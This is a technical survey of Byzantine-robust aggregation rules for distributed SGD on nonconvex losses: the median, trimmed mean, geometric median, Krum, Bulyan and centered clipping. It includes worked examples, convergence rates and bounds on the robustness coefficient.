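# Byzantine-robust distributed training for nonconvex losses

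## Distributed gradient descent and what a Byzantine worker can do to it

Training a large neural network takes more computation than one machine can supply in reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many. Most of the theory studies a setup in which a central server holds the model, each worker machine computes a gradient, which is a vector indicating how the model should change, and the server combines what the workers send into one update. Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how to combine these vectors when some of them are wrong. A *Byzantine worker* may send the server any vector in any round, either because an attacker controls it or because it is broken. An *honest worker* follows the protocol and sends gradients computed on its own data.

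The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines a group of generals, some of them possibly traitors, who have to reach a common decision. The traitors "may do anything they wish", and machine learning makes the same assumption about Byzantine workers. The paper requires that the loyal generals agree on one plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. It leaves the second condition informal because a formal version would have to define a bad plan. In distributed training, the second condition is most of the problem, and a bad update can be defined as one that fails to reduce the honest workers' loss.

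### One training round

The model's parameters form a vector x of d numbers, and the loss f(x) measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves x the opposite way. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) each worker estimates it from a small random sample, called a minibatch. With n workers, round t runs as follows.

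1. The server broadcasts the current parameters xₜ to all workers.
2. Worker i draws a minibatch and computes its gradient gᵢ at xₜ.
3. Every worker sends its gᵢ to the server.
4. The server forms the average ḡ = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n and takes a step of size γ, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γḡ.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on the subject, uses the same synchronous rounds and adds the rule that the server counts a worker's vector as zero if the worker sends nothing.

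Averaging reduces noise because the minibatch errors of different workers are independent and partly cancel. The average of n estimates has 1/n the variance of a single estimate. Zhang, De Sa and colleagues (2016) point out in *Parallel SGD* that M workers that average at every step are statistically the same as one worker with minibatches of size M. This variance reduction is the benefit of using more machines, and any replacement for the average has to keep as much of it as possible.

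### Why one bad worker controls the average

Suppose worker n is Byzantine and whoever controls it wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

A Byzantine worker that knows the other n − 1 gradients can make the average equal any vector U by sending nU minus their sum. When the server adds all n vectors, the other gradients cancel, leaving nU, and dividing by n gives U. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and nine of ten workers honestly send the gradient 1, so the parameter should decrease. If the tenth sends −19, the sum is −10 and the average is −1, so the parameter increases by the same amount instead.

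Blanchard and colleagues prove the same result for every linear combination with nonzero weights λ₁, …, λₙ, so unequal weights do not help. The Byzantine worker subtracts the weighted sum of the other gradients from U and divides by its own weight λₙ. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which worker was Byzantine. The worker must know the other gradients to make the result exactly U, but it can do damage without them. For example, a faulty machine that returns 10⁹ in one coordinate shifts the average of ten workers by about 10⁸ in that coordinate.

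An older remedy in distributed computing is to have several machines carry out the same operations and agree on the result. Blanchard and colleagues argue that this suits training badly. If all workers process the same sample, they no longer divide the work. If they process different samples and vote on an update, they cannot check that a proposed update came from real data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, note that error-correcting schemes that use redundancy exist for settings where one party fully controls the workers, such as a datacenter, but do not carry over to federated learning, where the data stays with many untrusted participants.

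### The fault model

Of the n workers, b are Byzantine and h = n − b are honest, and δ = b/n is the Byzantine fraction. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine. Almost all the theory requires b < n/2. To see why, suppose five of ten workers send vectors close to u and the other five send vectors close to v. The vectors do not reveal which five workers are honest. An attacker can place v as far from u as it likes, so the server's output will be far from at least one of the two, and the honest vectors may be close to that one. Karimireddy and colleagues state the corresponding limit for δ above one half, where the error of any aggregation rule can be infinite.

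The Byzantine generals problem is harder than the problem of training with one server and Byzantine workers. Lamport and colleagues show that with oral messages, whose content the sender fully controls, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Much of that difficulty arises because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A worker can't do this when it reports only to the server, and the server sends the same parameters to every worker.

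All of this requires the server to work correctly. Blanchard and colleagues assume this in a footnote and suggest replicating the server if its failure is a concern. That is more practical than replicating the workers because it doesn't duplicate the compute-intensive gradient calculations.

The Byzantine workers are assumed to know the server's rule, to see every honest vector of the current round before choosing their own, and to coordinate with each other. Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also assume that they know the step size and the whole history of the run. Few real intruders would have this much access, but the assumption is sensible for a guarantee because a bound that holds against such an adversary also holds against weaker ones and against accidental faults, such as a bad memory chip. However,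 the resulting bounds are pessimistic for ordinary faults.

The model does not let a Byzantine worker enroll under several names to outvote the honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest preventing this by registering all participants beforehand. They also assume that the set of Byzantine workers stays the same throughout the run, as does the model here. Roberts and Smyth let the identities change between rounds, which matters when a defense relies on what a worker sent earlier.

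### The loss that counts, and two assumptions about it

Let fᵢ be the loss on worker i's data. A Byzantine worker's data may be worthless or poisoned, so there is no reason to want a model that fits it. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, follow what is now standard practice and take as the target the average over the honest workers only:

f(x) = (1/h) Σ fᵢ(x), summed over honest i.

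The server cannot evaluate this function because it does not know which terms to include, but an analyst can use it to judge the outcome. If all honest workers sample from the same distribution, every fᵢ equals f, and leaving out b workers only means that averaging removes less noise. The problem is harder when honest workers have different data, because their gradients then differ even without noise.

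The first assumption is *smoothness*. The loss f is L-smooth if its gradient cannot change faster than L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

A large L means sharp curvature. What the proofs use is a consequence of this, namely that a quadratic caps the loss at any new point y:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

The gradient at x therefore remains informative for a step of length on the order of 1/L times the gradient's norm. With a longer step, curvature may undo the decrease in the loss.

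The second assumption concerns *gradient noise*. An honest worker's minibatch gradient equals its full gradient on average, and its expected squared distance from that full gradient is at most σ². The noise is independent across honest workers. Because σ² bounds the total noise over all d coordinates, it tends to be large for large models. The gradient of a minibatch of m independent examples has 1/m the variance of a single example's gradient. Gradient noise slows training even without an attack, and it also makes malicious vectors harder to detect, because honest vectors already differ from one another by an amount of order σ.

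Neither assumption requires f to be convex. A convex function lies on or below the line segment between any two points of its graph, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. The loss of a neural network is generally nonconvex. It can have local minima with different loss values, and saddle points where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

### Why the guarantee is a small gradient

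For nonconvex losses, the natural goal of finding a point with nearly the lowest possible loss is intractable in general. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, cite a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that if f is only known to be smooth, the number of evaluations needed to get within ε of the minimum grows in the worst case at least like (1/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of parameters. With ε = 0.1 and 100 parameters, that is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰. Finding a local minimum is also too ambitious a goal, since even testing whether a given point is a local minimum is intractable in general, as Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) observe in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*.

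Gradient descent with exact gradients reaches a point with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε in at most 2LΔ₀/ε² steps, where Δ₀ = f(x₀) − f* is the gap between the loss at the start and its greatest lower bound f*. This bound does not depend on the dimension d. Theorists therefore aim for *stationarity*, meaning a gradient close to zero, and measure it by the squared gradient norm averaged over the run. *Parallel Restarted SGD with Faster Convergence and Less Communication* (2018) justifies this choice by noting that a convergence rate for the loss value itself is generally impossible in nonconvex problems. *Complexity Lower Bounds of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms for Non-convex Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the same goal and counts the gradient calls needed to reach an approximately stationary point.

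Near-stationarity is a substantially weaker guarantee than near-optimality. The function cos x is smooth with L = 1, and its gradient is zero at x = 0, where the function is at its maximum. Gradient descent would rarely stay at such a point, but the bound alone does not exclude it. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that near-stationarity does not guarantee any type of optimality for arbitrary smooth functions. They defend studying it because in some problems, such as phase retrieval and certain forms of matrix completion, every suitable stationary point is nearly a global minimum, and because local search works well in practice on neural networks. The second reason is empirical and gives no guarantee for a Byzantine-robust method.

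The theorem also doesn't guarantee test accuracy. If each fᵢ is an average over a worker's stored examples, as in the setup of Roberts and Smyth, the theorem applies to the training loss and not to the loss on new data. A small average gradient also doesn't rule out targeted attacks, which Roberts and Smyth distinguish from untargeted ones. Untargeted attacks aim to lower accuracy overall, while targeted attacks change the model's behavior on a chosen subset of inputs. If that subset is rare in the honest data, it contributes very little to ∇f, so a model can be nearly stationary and still behave badly on those inputs.

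### The rate without an attack

The obvious baseline for a robust method is ordinary averaging with b = 0. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the basic bound for one source of noisy gradients. Replacing σ² with σ²/n extends their argument to n workers.

Insert the step xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γḡ into the quadratic cap:

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ⟨∇f(xₜ), ḡ⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖ḡ‖².

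Now take expectations. The average ḡ is correct on average, so the inner product becomes ‖∇f(xₜ)‖². The expected value of ‖ḡ‖² is at most ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + σ²/n. If γ ≤ 1/L, then in expectation each round lowers the loss by at least (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖², minus a noise penalty of Lγ²σ²/(2n). Over T rounds the total decrease cannot exceed Δ₀. Adding up the rounds and dividing by γT/2 gives

average of E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ₀/(γT) + Lγσ²/n.

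A larger step shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best compromise has γ proportional to √(n/T)/σ, subject to the cap 1/L, and yields

average of E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ₀/T + 2σ√(2LΔ₀/(nT)).

For long runs the second term dominates, so with L and Δ₀ fixed, the attack-free rate is of order σ/√(nT). Quadrupling either the number of workers or the number of rounds halves the bound. This means n workers reach a given accuracy in about 1/n of the rounds that one worker needs, a property known as linear speedup. *Second-Order Convergence of Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) quotes the same rates, 1/√K for one worker after K steps and 1/√(MK) for M synchronized workers.

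The bound applies to the average squared gradient norm over the run, and the final model's may be larger. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return an iterate picked at random, whose expected squared gradient norm is exactly that average when the step size is constant. Returning the iterate with the smallest gradient norm would be better, but the algorithm has access only to noisy gradients and cannot identify that iterate.

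Arjevani and colleagues prove that under these two assumptions every algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times LΔ₀σ²/ε⁴ gradient estimates to bring the expected gradient norm down to ε. Averaged SGD uses nT estimates and matches this bound up to a constant. A faster rate requires a further assumption, for instance that the minibatch gradients themselves vary smoothly with x. When a robust method falls short of σ/√(nT) under the same assumptions, the shortfall comes from tolerating Byzantine workers.

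A single Byzantine worker breaks the derivation at the step that takes expectations, because the inner product of ∇f(xₜ) with the average no longer has to equal ‖∇f(xₜ)‖², or even be positive. If the gradients are noise-free and the worker chooses U = −∇f(xₜ), the server performs gradient ascent, and for any γ below 2/L the loss rises in every round until the gradient vanishes. To recover a similar bound, the server has to replace the average with a function of the n vectors whose output stays near the average of the honest vectors, whatever the b Byzantine vectors contain.

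## The aggregation rules: median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and centered clipping

An aggregation rule is the function the server uses to turn the n received vectors g₁, …, gₙ into one update. Since no weighted average is Byzantine-robust, every rule below either ignores some of the vectors or limits how much each one can contribute.

To compare the rules, suppose seven workers each send a single number. The five honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the two Byzantine ones both send −10. The honest mean is 1.02, but the plain average of all seven is −2.13, which has the wrong sign. The table gives each rule's output on these numbers, the number b of Byzantine workers it can handle, and its running time. A running time of O(nd) grows in proportion to the number of workers n times the number of coordinates d.

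| Rule | Condition on b | Server cost per round | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | b = 0 | O(nd) | −2.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | b < n/2 | O(nd) | 0.9 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | b < n/2, with a known upper bound on b | O(nd) | 0.867 |
| Geometric median | b < n/2 | O(nd) per pass | 0.9 |
| Krum | b < (n − 2)/2 | O(n²(d + log n)) | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 5 vectors | b < n/2 | as Krum | 1.02 |
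| Bulyan | b ≤ (n − 3)/4 | O(n²d) | none (b = 2 needs 11 workers) |
| Centered clipping, one step | b ≤ n/10 in the proof | O(nd) per step | 0.843 |

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate as a separate list of n numbers and takes the middle one:

[z]ₖ = median([g₁]ₖ, …, [gₙ]ₖ) for k = 1, …, d.

In the example, the sorted list is −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, so the median is the fourth entry, 0.9. As long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the Byzantine ones are. The server doesn't need to know b to compute it.

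The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other n − 2b. With b = 2, the server drops both −10s along with 1.1 and 1.4, and the average of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 is 0.867. This is below the honest mean because both Byzantine values are at the low end, so trimming the high end removes two honest values. The server has to know an upper bound on b. If it assumes one Byzantine worker when there are two, one −10 remains and the result is −1.26.

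Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed both rules in a setting where each worker stores N examples and computes its gradient over all of them. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upward at least as much as some fixed quadratic), the error in the learned parameters, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on d, is of order

- δ/√N + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean,
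- δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median.

They also show that no algorithm can improve on the first rate. The term δ/√N is the bias that Byzantine workers can cause, and 1/√(nN) is the ordinary sampling error of all the data. The median has an extra 1/N term because a worker's average over N examples is close to normally distributed but keeps some of the skew of the individual examples, so its median differs slightly from its mean. That gap does not shrink when more workers join, but it is harmless if each worker holds at least about as many examples as there are workers.

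Both rules are weak in high dimension because they do not account for how the coordinates relate to each other. Suppose the gradient noise has standard deviation at most λ in any single direction. An attacker can then bias each coordinate by about λ√δ, and over d coordinates these biases combine to λ√(δd). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives λ√δ as the best achievable error when nothing more is known about the noise. For a model with a million parameters, the gap is a factor of 1,000. More elaborate estimators avoid the factor √d, but Karimireddy and colleagues object that their computation is quadratic in d, and that it is unclear whether a better estimate of the mean leads to better training.

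### Geometric median

The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors:

z = the v that minimizes ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖.

The plain average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a vector ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances, so every vector pulls equally hard at any distance, and a Byzantine worker gains nothing by sending a more extreme vector in the same direction. For an odd number of scalars, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is again 0.9 in the example.

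*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) builds a training method on this rule. It uses a classical bound, which states that the distance from any point to the geometric median is at most 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) times the distance from that point to the farthest honest vector. In the example, the factor is 10/3 and the farthest honest value lies 0.38 from the honest mean, so the bound allows an error of 1.27, while the actual error is 0.12. The factor goes to infinity as δ approaches one half. Because the bound depends on the farthest honest vector, a single unlucky minibatch can also make it too loose to be useful.

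There is no closed formula for the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. Pillutla and colleagues use a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeats a weighted average:

z ← (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/max(ν, ‖z − gᵢ‖).

Distant vectors get small weights, and the small constant ν prevents division by zero when z lands on one of the vectors. The paper reports a good solution within three to five passes and uses three in its experiments. Its analysis assumes that the vectors do not all lie on one line. The seven scalars all lie on one line, and three passes starting from their plain average give −0.51, 0.34 and 0.69, still well short of 0.9.

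The method is designed for federated learning with a privacy requirement, so the server never sees an individual vector and each device computes its own weight. A device can defeat the method by sending a false weight, so the paper does not claim Byzantine robustness. The method also aggregates model parameters after several local steps, while the other rules here aggregate gradients. Neither restriction comes from the geometric median itself, and a server that receives the gradients openly can compute the weights.

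### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach is to use one of the received vectors as the update. Choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others fails against two colluding workers, as Blanchard and colleagues explain. One worker sends a vector far from the honest ones, which drags the overall average away from them, and the other sends that average, which by construction has the smallest sum. In the example, if one Byzantine worker sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, the server picks −15.8. Searching instead for the n − b vectors that lie closest together is more robust but impractically slow, since with 100 workers and b = 20 there are more than 10²⁰ subsets to check.

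Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) published in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, keeps the idea of a close group but looks only at each vector's neighbors:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. Give each vector gᵢ a score s(i), the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbors.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score.

With n = 7 and b = 2, each score covers three neighbors. The honest values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 score 0.29, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.50. Each −10 is at distance zero from the other, but its next two neighbors are honest, so its score is about 233. Krum outputs 0.9, which has the lowest score. The condition n > 2b + 2 ensures that every Byzantine vector has honest vectors among its scored neighbors, so it can get a low score only by being close to them. Step 1 takes most of the computation, which makes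 Krum slower than the median when there are many workers.

A later variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) counts one more neighbor per score and works for any b < n/2. On the seven numbers, it selects 1.0. This small change in the definition changes the result, which shows that Krum's output depends on the noise of whichever worker it selects.

Krum's first drawback in ordinary use is that it outputs a single worker's minibatch gradient, which gives up the variance reduction that justified using many workers. The original proof also requires the norm of the true gradient to exceed σ times a factor that can grow in proportion to n, a condition that fails near a stationary point. For n = 7 and b = 2, the factor is already 7.3.

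Multi-Krum outputs the mean of m vectors, which recovers part of the averaging that Krum loses. Blanchard and colleagues defined it as running Krum m times, removing the chosen vector after each run. They also mentioned computing the scores once and averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores, which takes less computation, but they left the resilience of this version as an open question. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use this second definition and present what they call the first proof that it is robust. That claim needs some qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee for a close variant, under another definition of robustness. Bareilles and colleagues also note that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum, and that it beat Krum on both robustness and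 training speed in published comparisons.

With m = n − b = 5, Multi-Krum selects all five honest values in the example and returns exactly 1.02. This works only because −10 is easy to reject. Bareilles and colleagues construct a harder case. In its seven-worker version, the honest workers send −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean −0.4, and the two Byzantine workers each send 0.99. The −1s are slightly farther from the zeros than the 0.99s are, so the server discards the −1s and returns +0.396.

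### One bad coordinate, and Bulyan

Krum compares vectors by their total distance, and in high dimension honest vectors are far apart. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation s. Two honest gradients then differ by about 2s² in squared distance per coordinate, or 2ds² altogether. A Byzantine worker sees the honest gradients and can average them, which yields a vector with little noise of its own, at a squared distance of only about ds² from each honest one. It then adds an error c to a single coordinate. The squared distance rises to ds² + c², which is still below 2ds² as long as

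c < s√d.

So the altered vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, and Krum selects it. With a million parameters, the attacked coordinate can be wrong by nearly 1,000 times its normal noise. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) identified this weakness in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and concluded that proving convergence is not enough. By total distance, the malicious vector is no worse than an ordinary noisy gradient. But ordinary noise is spread over all coordinates and changes from round to round, while the attacker can push the same parameter in the same direction every time. Multi-Krum only reduces the error, to c/m if one such vector is selected.

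Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives it in this form:

1. Use Krum repeatedly to select n − 2b − 2 vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values.
3. In each coordinate, average the n − 4b − 2 selected values closest to that median.

The first step removes vectors that are far away as a whole. It may keep up to b vectors of the kind just described, but most of the selected vectors are still honest, so the median of every coordinate stays within the honest range. A Byzantine value then enters the average only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value that the server leaves out, so a coordinate that is wrong by 1,000 times the noise would be excluded.

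Bulyan needs more workers than Krum to tolerate the same number of Byzantine ones. Step 3 needs at least one value to average, so n must be at least 4b + 3. With 100 workers, Krum tolerates up to 48 Byzantine workers and Bulyan up to 24. The server computes the pairwise distances once and reuses them, which reduces the computation needed for the repeated selection.

With seven workers, Bulyan allows only b = 1, so it cannot run on the example, which has two faulty workers. Suppose instead that one of those two is honest and sends 1.0. Krum then selects 0.9, then 1.0, then either the other 1.0 or 1.1, which tie. The median of these three is 1.0 either way, and with the minimum number of workers, as here, Bulyan outputs this median. The mean of the honest values is now 1.017.

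*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes Bulyan slightly differently, with n − 2b vectors selected. In that version, Krum's last run has only 2b + 1 vectors, two fewer than Krum requires. The paper also argues that Bulyan inherits the weaknesses of both its selection and trimming steps, because neither filters out a small-bias attack, whose vectors stay within the spread of the honest ones.

### Centered clipping

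Centered clipping keeps every vector but limits how far each can move the result. The server starts from a guess v and repeats

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

A vector within distance τ of v contributes its full difference from v, while a vector farther away contributes a step of length τ toward it. The Byzantine workers together can therefore shift v by at most δτ in each repetition.

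With v starting at 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the honest workers' differences from v are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the server clips both Byzantine differences from −10.9 to −0.5. The seven differences then sum to −0.4, and dividing by seven gives −0.057, so v moves to 0.843. This is farther from the honest mean than 0.9, and more steps increase the error slightly until v settles at 0.8. The error stays bounded, but the two Byzantine workers pull v in the same direction at every step, and only the spread of the honest workers' values offsets them.

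The result depends on both the radius and the starting point. With τ above 10.9, one step from 0.9 clips nothing and returns the plain average, −2.13. With τ = 0.5 and a start at −10, v moves toward the honest workers' values by only 0.36 per step. Karimireddy and colleagues, who proposed the rule, start by default from the previous round's output, which is usually close to the current honest average. They report that a single step is often enough. Starting from the previous output also carries some information from one round to the next, which the other rules here don't do.

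The proof covers only δ ≤ 0.1. In it, each step multiplies the starting error by 9.7δ, which is less than one only if δ is below about 0.103. Two Byzantine workers out of seven are well outside that range. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the constants, and their experiments went well beyond the range the proof covers. They trained an image classifier with 25 workers, of which 5 were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in one, and centered clipping gave the best accuracy in almost all of the tests. Accuracy changed little as they varied the clipping radius τ from 0.1 to 1,000. That is encouraging for the attacks they tried, but it can't hold for every attack, because a large enough τ turns the rule back into the plain average.

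### Errors without any Byzantine worker

The median, the geometric median and Krum all return a vector near the middle of those received, which can differ from the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in which an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, but the coordinate-wise median, Krum and Bulyan all return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. Skewed noise has a similar effect. For a distribution with density 3/x⁴ above 1, the mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, so the median is biased even with unlimited data. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that on some simple convex problems ordinary averaged SGD converges, while the median, the geometric median and Krum miss the optimum for any number of workers.

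Imbalanced training data can cause the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made each class half as common as the one before it. They divided the data evenly among 16 honest workers that each used one example per round. Most of the gradients in a round then came from the two most common classes, and the rules treated the rest as outliers. Accuracy under the median, the geometric median and Krum stopped at about 75%, the share of the data in those two classes. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy.

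Larger minibatches reduce the problem because averaging over more examples makes the noise less skewed. Bucketing, which averages groups of vectors before applying the rule, helps for the same reason. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image recognition with large minibatches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with imbalanced datasets and language tasks, where a few rare examples can account for much of the gradient.

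## How far an aggregation rule can be from the honest average

An aggregation error matters more when the honest vectors are closer together. An error of 0.1 is small if honest gradients typically differ by 1, but large if they differ by 0.01. *Fixing by Mixing* therefore measures a rule's error as a multiple of the honest vectors' spread, and Ruan and colleagues base their convergence analysis on the same measure.

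### The robustness coefficient κ

Let A be an aggregation rule. For any set S of h = n − b workers, write ḡ(S) for the average of their vectors. The rule is (b, κ)-robust if

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ(S)‖² ≤ κ · (1/h) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ(S)‖², summed over i in S,

for every list of n vectors and every such set S. The factor after κ is the variance of the vectors in S. The *robustness coefficient* κ therefore bounds the squared error as a multiple of the honest variance. With κ = 0 the rule would always return the honest average. For comparison, using the vector of one honest worker picked at random gives an expected squared error of exactly 1 times the variance.

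In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.0536. The median is 0.12 from the honest mean, so its squared error is 0.0144, or 0.27 times the honest variance. This ratio is 0.44 for the trimmed mean, 0.59 for one step of centered clipping, and 185 for the plain average.

The ratio from one example does not determine κ, because the definition covers every set S. The server cannot identify the five honest workers, and the same seven numbers could have come from honest workers sending both −10s and Byzantine workers sending 1.1 and 1.4. The honest average would then be −3.48. The median would still be 0.9, with a squared error of 0.68 times the variance.

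Karimireddy and colleagues, in *Learning from History*, had earlier used a definition with two parameters. They treat the honest vectors as independent random vectors whose expected squared distance from each other is at most ρ². A rule is (δ_max, c)-robust if, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to δ_max,

E‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − honest average‖² ≤ cδρ².

A (b, κ)-robust rule satisfies the older definition with c = κ/(2δ), because the squared distance between honest vectors, averaged over all pairs, is twice their variance. For c to stay fixed as δ falls, κ has to fall in proportion to δ. Karimireddy and colleagues wanted this property because classical robust statisticians focused on the *breakdown point*, the fraction of bad inputs at which no finite error bound can hold, and paid less attention to the size of the error below it.

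The κ bound holds for every input, whereas the older bound holds only on average, so a randomized rule can satisfy the older bound and still do badly in some rounds. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) also require the rule to work without ρ as an input, since the honest spread changes during training while δ does not. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a similar form with δ times a coefficient in place of κ.

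The proven constants can be very large. For centered clipping, the proof gives c = 4000, which at δ = 0.1 allows a squared error of up to 800 times the honest variance. Such a bound describes how the error scales with δ but is of little use for predicting its size.

### The lower limit on κ

No rule can have κ below b/(n − 2b). *Fixing by Mixing* proves this using a case where n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1.

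1. If the workers sending 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero. The definition then allows no error, so the rule must return 0.
2. The honest group might instead consist of the b workers sending 1 and n − 2b of those sending 0. Its average is b/(n − b) and its variance is b(n − 2b)/(n − b)².
3. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the case of step 2, its squared error is b²/(n − b)², which is b/(n − 2b) times the variance.

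With seven workers and b = 2, the honest average in step 2 is 0.4, the squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24. The ratio of squared error to variance is 2/3, so the median's 0.27 in the original example came from a favorable input.

If a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine, the limit is δ/(1 − 2δ). It is 0.125 at δ = 0.1, 0.33 at δ = 0.2 and 2 at δ = 0.4, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 0.5. Adding workers does not lower it if δ stays the same. Once a third of the workers are Byzantine, the limit reaches 1, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error than the expected error of one honest vector picked at random.

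The argument assumes that the server has only the n vectors to work with. Ruan and colleagues note that the framework does not cover methods that score each worker against a clean dataset held by the server. They leave these methods out because such a dataset is often unavailable.

### Which rules improve as b falls

The table lists the values of κ that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for four rules, with numerical values for 100 workers. The Krum entry is for the variant that counts one more neighbor in each score.

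| Rule | Proven κ | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4((n − b)/(n − 2b))² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4((n − b)/(n − 2b))² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(n − b)/(n − 2b) | 6.06 | 6.75 | 18 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6b(n − b)/(n − 2b)² | 0.062 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Lower limit for any rule | b/(n − 2b) | 0.010 | 0.125 | 2 |

As b falls, the upper bound on κ goes to zero for the trimmed mean, but levels off at 4 for the median and the geometric median and at 6 for Krum. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that Krum is worse than the median. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, however, κ itself also stays away from zero. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send +1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. All three rules return +1, so their squared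 error equals the variance, although only one worker in 101 is Byzantine. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops one value at each end and returns 1/99. *Fixing by Mixing* uses this construction to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for the median, the geometric median and Krum whenever b is at least 1.

The trimmed mean does better than the median because it averages all but 2b of the values, while the median keeps only one or two per coordinate however small b is. A Byzantine value can survive the trimming only if honest values are cut at both ends, and at least one of those is at least as far from the honest average. This limits the damage to about b replaced values out of n.

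The geometric median's bound also improves on the older bound quoted earlier. Both multiply 2(n − b)/(n − 2b) by a distance, which in the older bound is the distance to the farthest honest vector. The newer proof sums the triangle inequality over all workers and gets the average honest distance instead, so one unlucky minibatch no longer determines the bound. In the seven-worker example, the guaranteed error falls from 1.27 to 0.77.

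None of these values depends on the number of coordinates d, but the error bound still does, because the honest variance sums the noise of all d coordinates. This is consistent with the known weakness of the median and trimmed mean in high dimension. A constant κ also permits the attack that puts a large error into one coordinate. Against Krum, the squared error in that coordinate could approach the noise variance of the whole vector. The median and trimmed mean prevent this because their bound holds in each coordinate separately.

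### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

A server has to choose its rule before it knows how many workers are Byzantine. Suppose it prepares for b̂ of them and only b are present. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that the error coefficient is then at least

b̂/(n − b − b̂).

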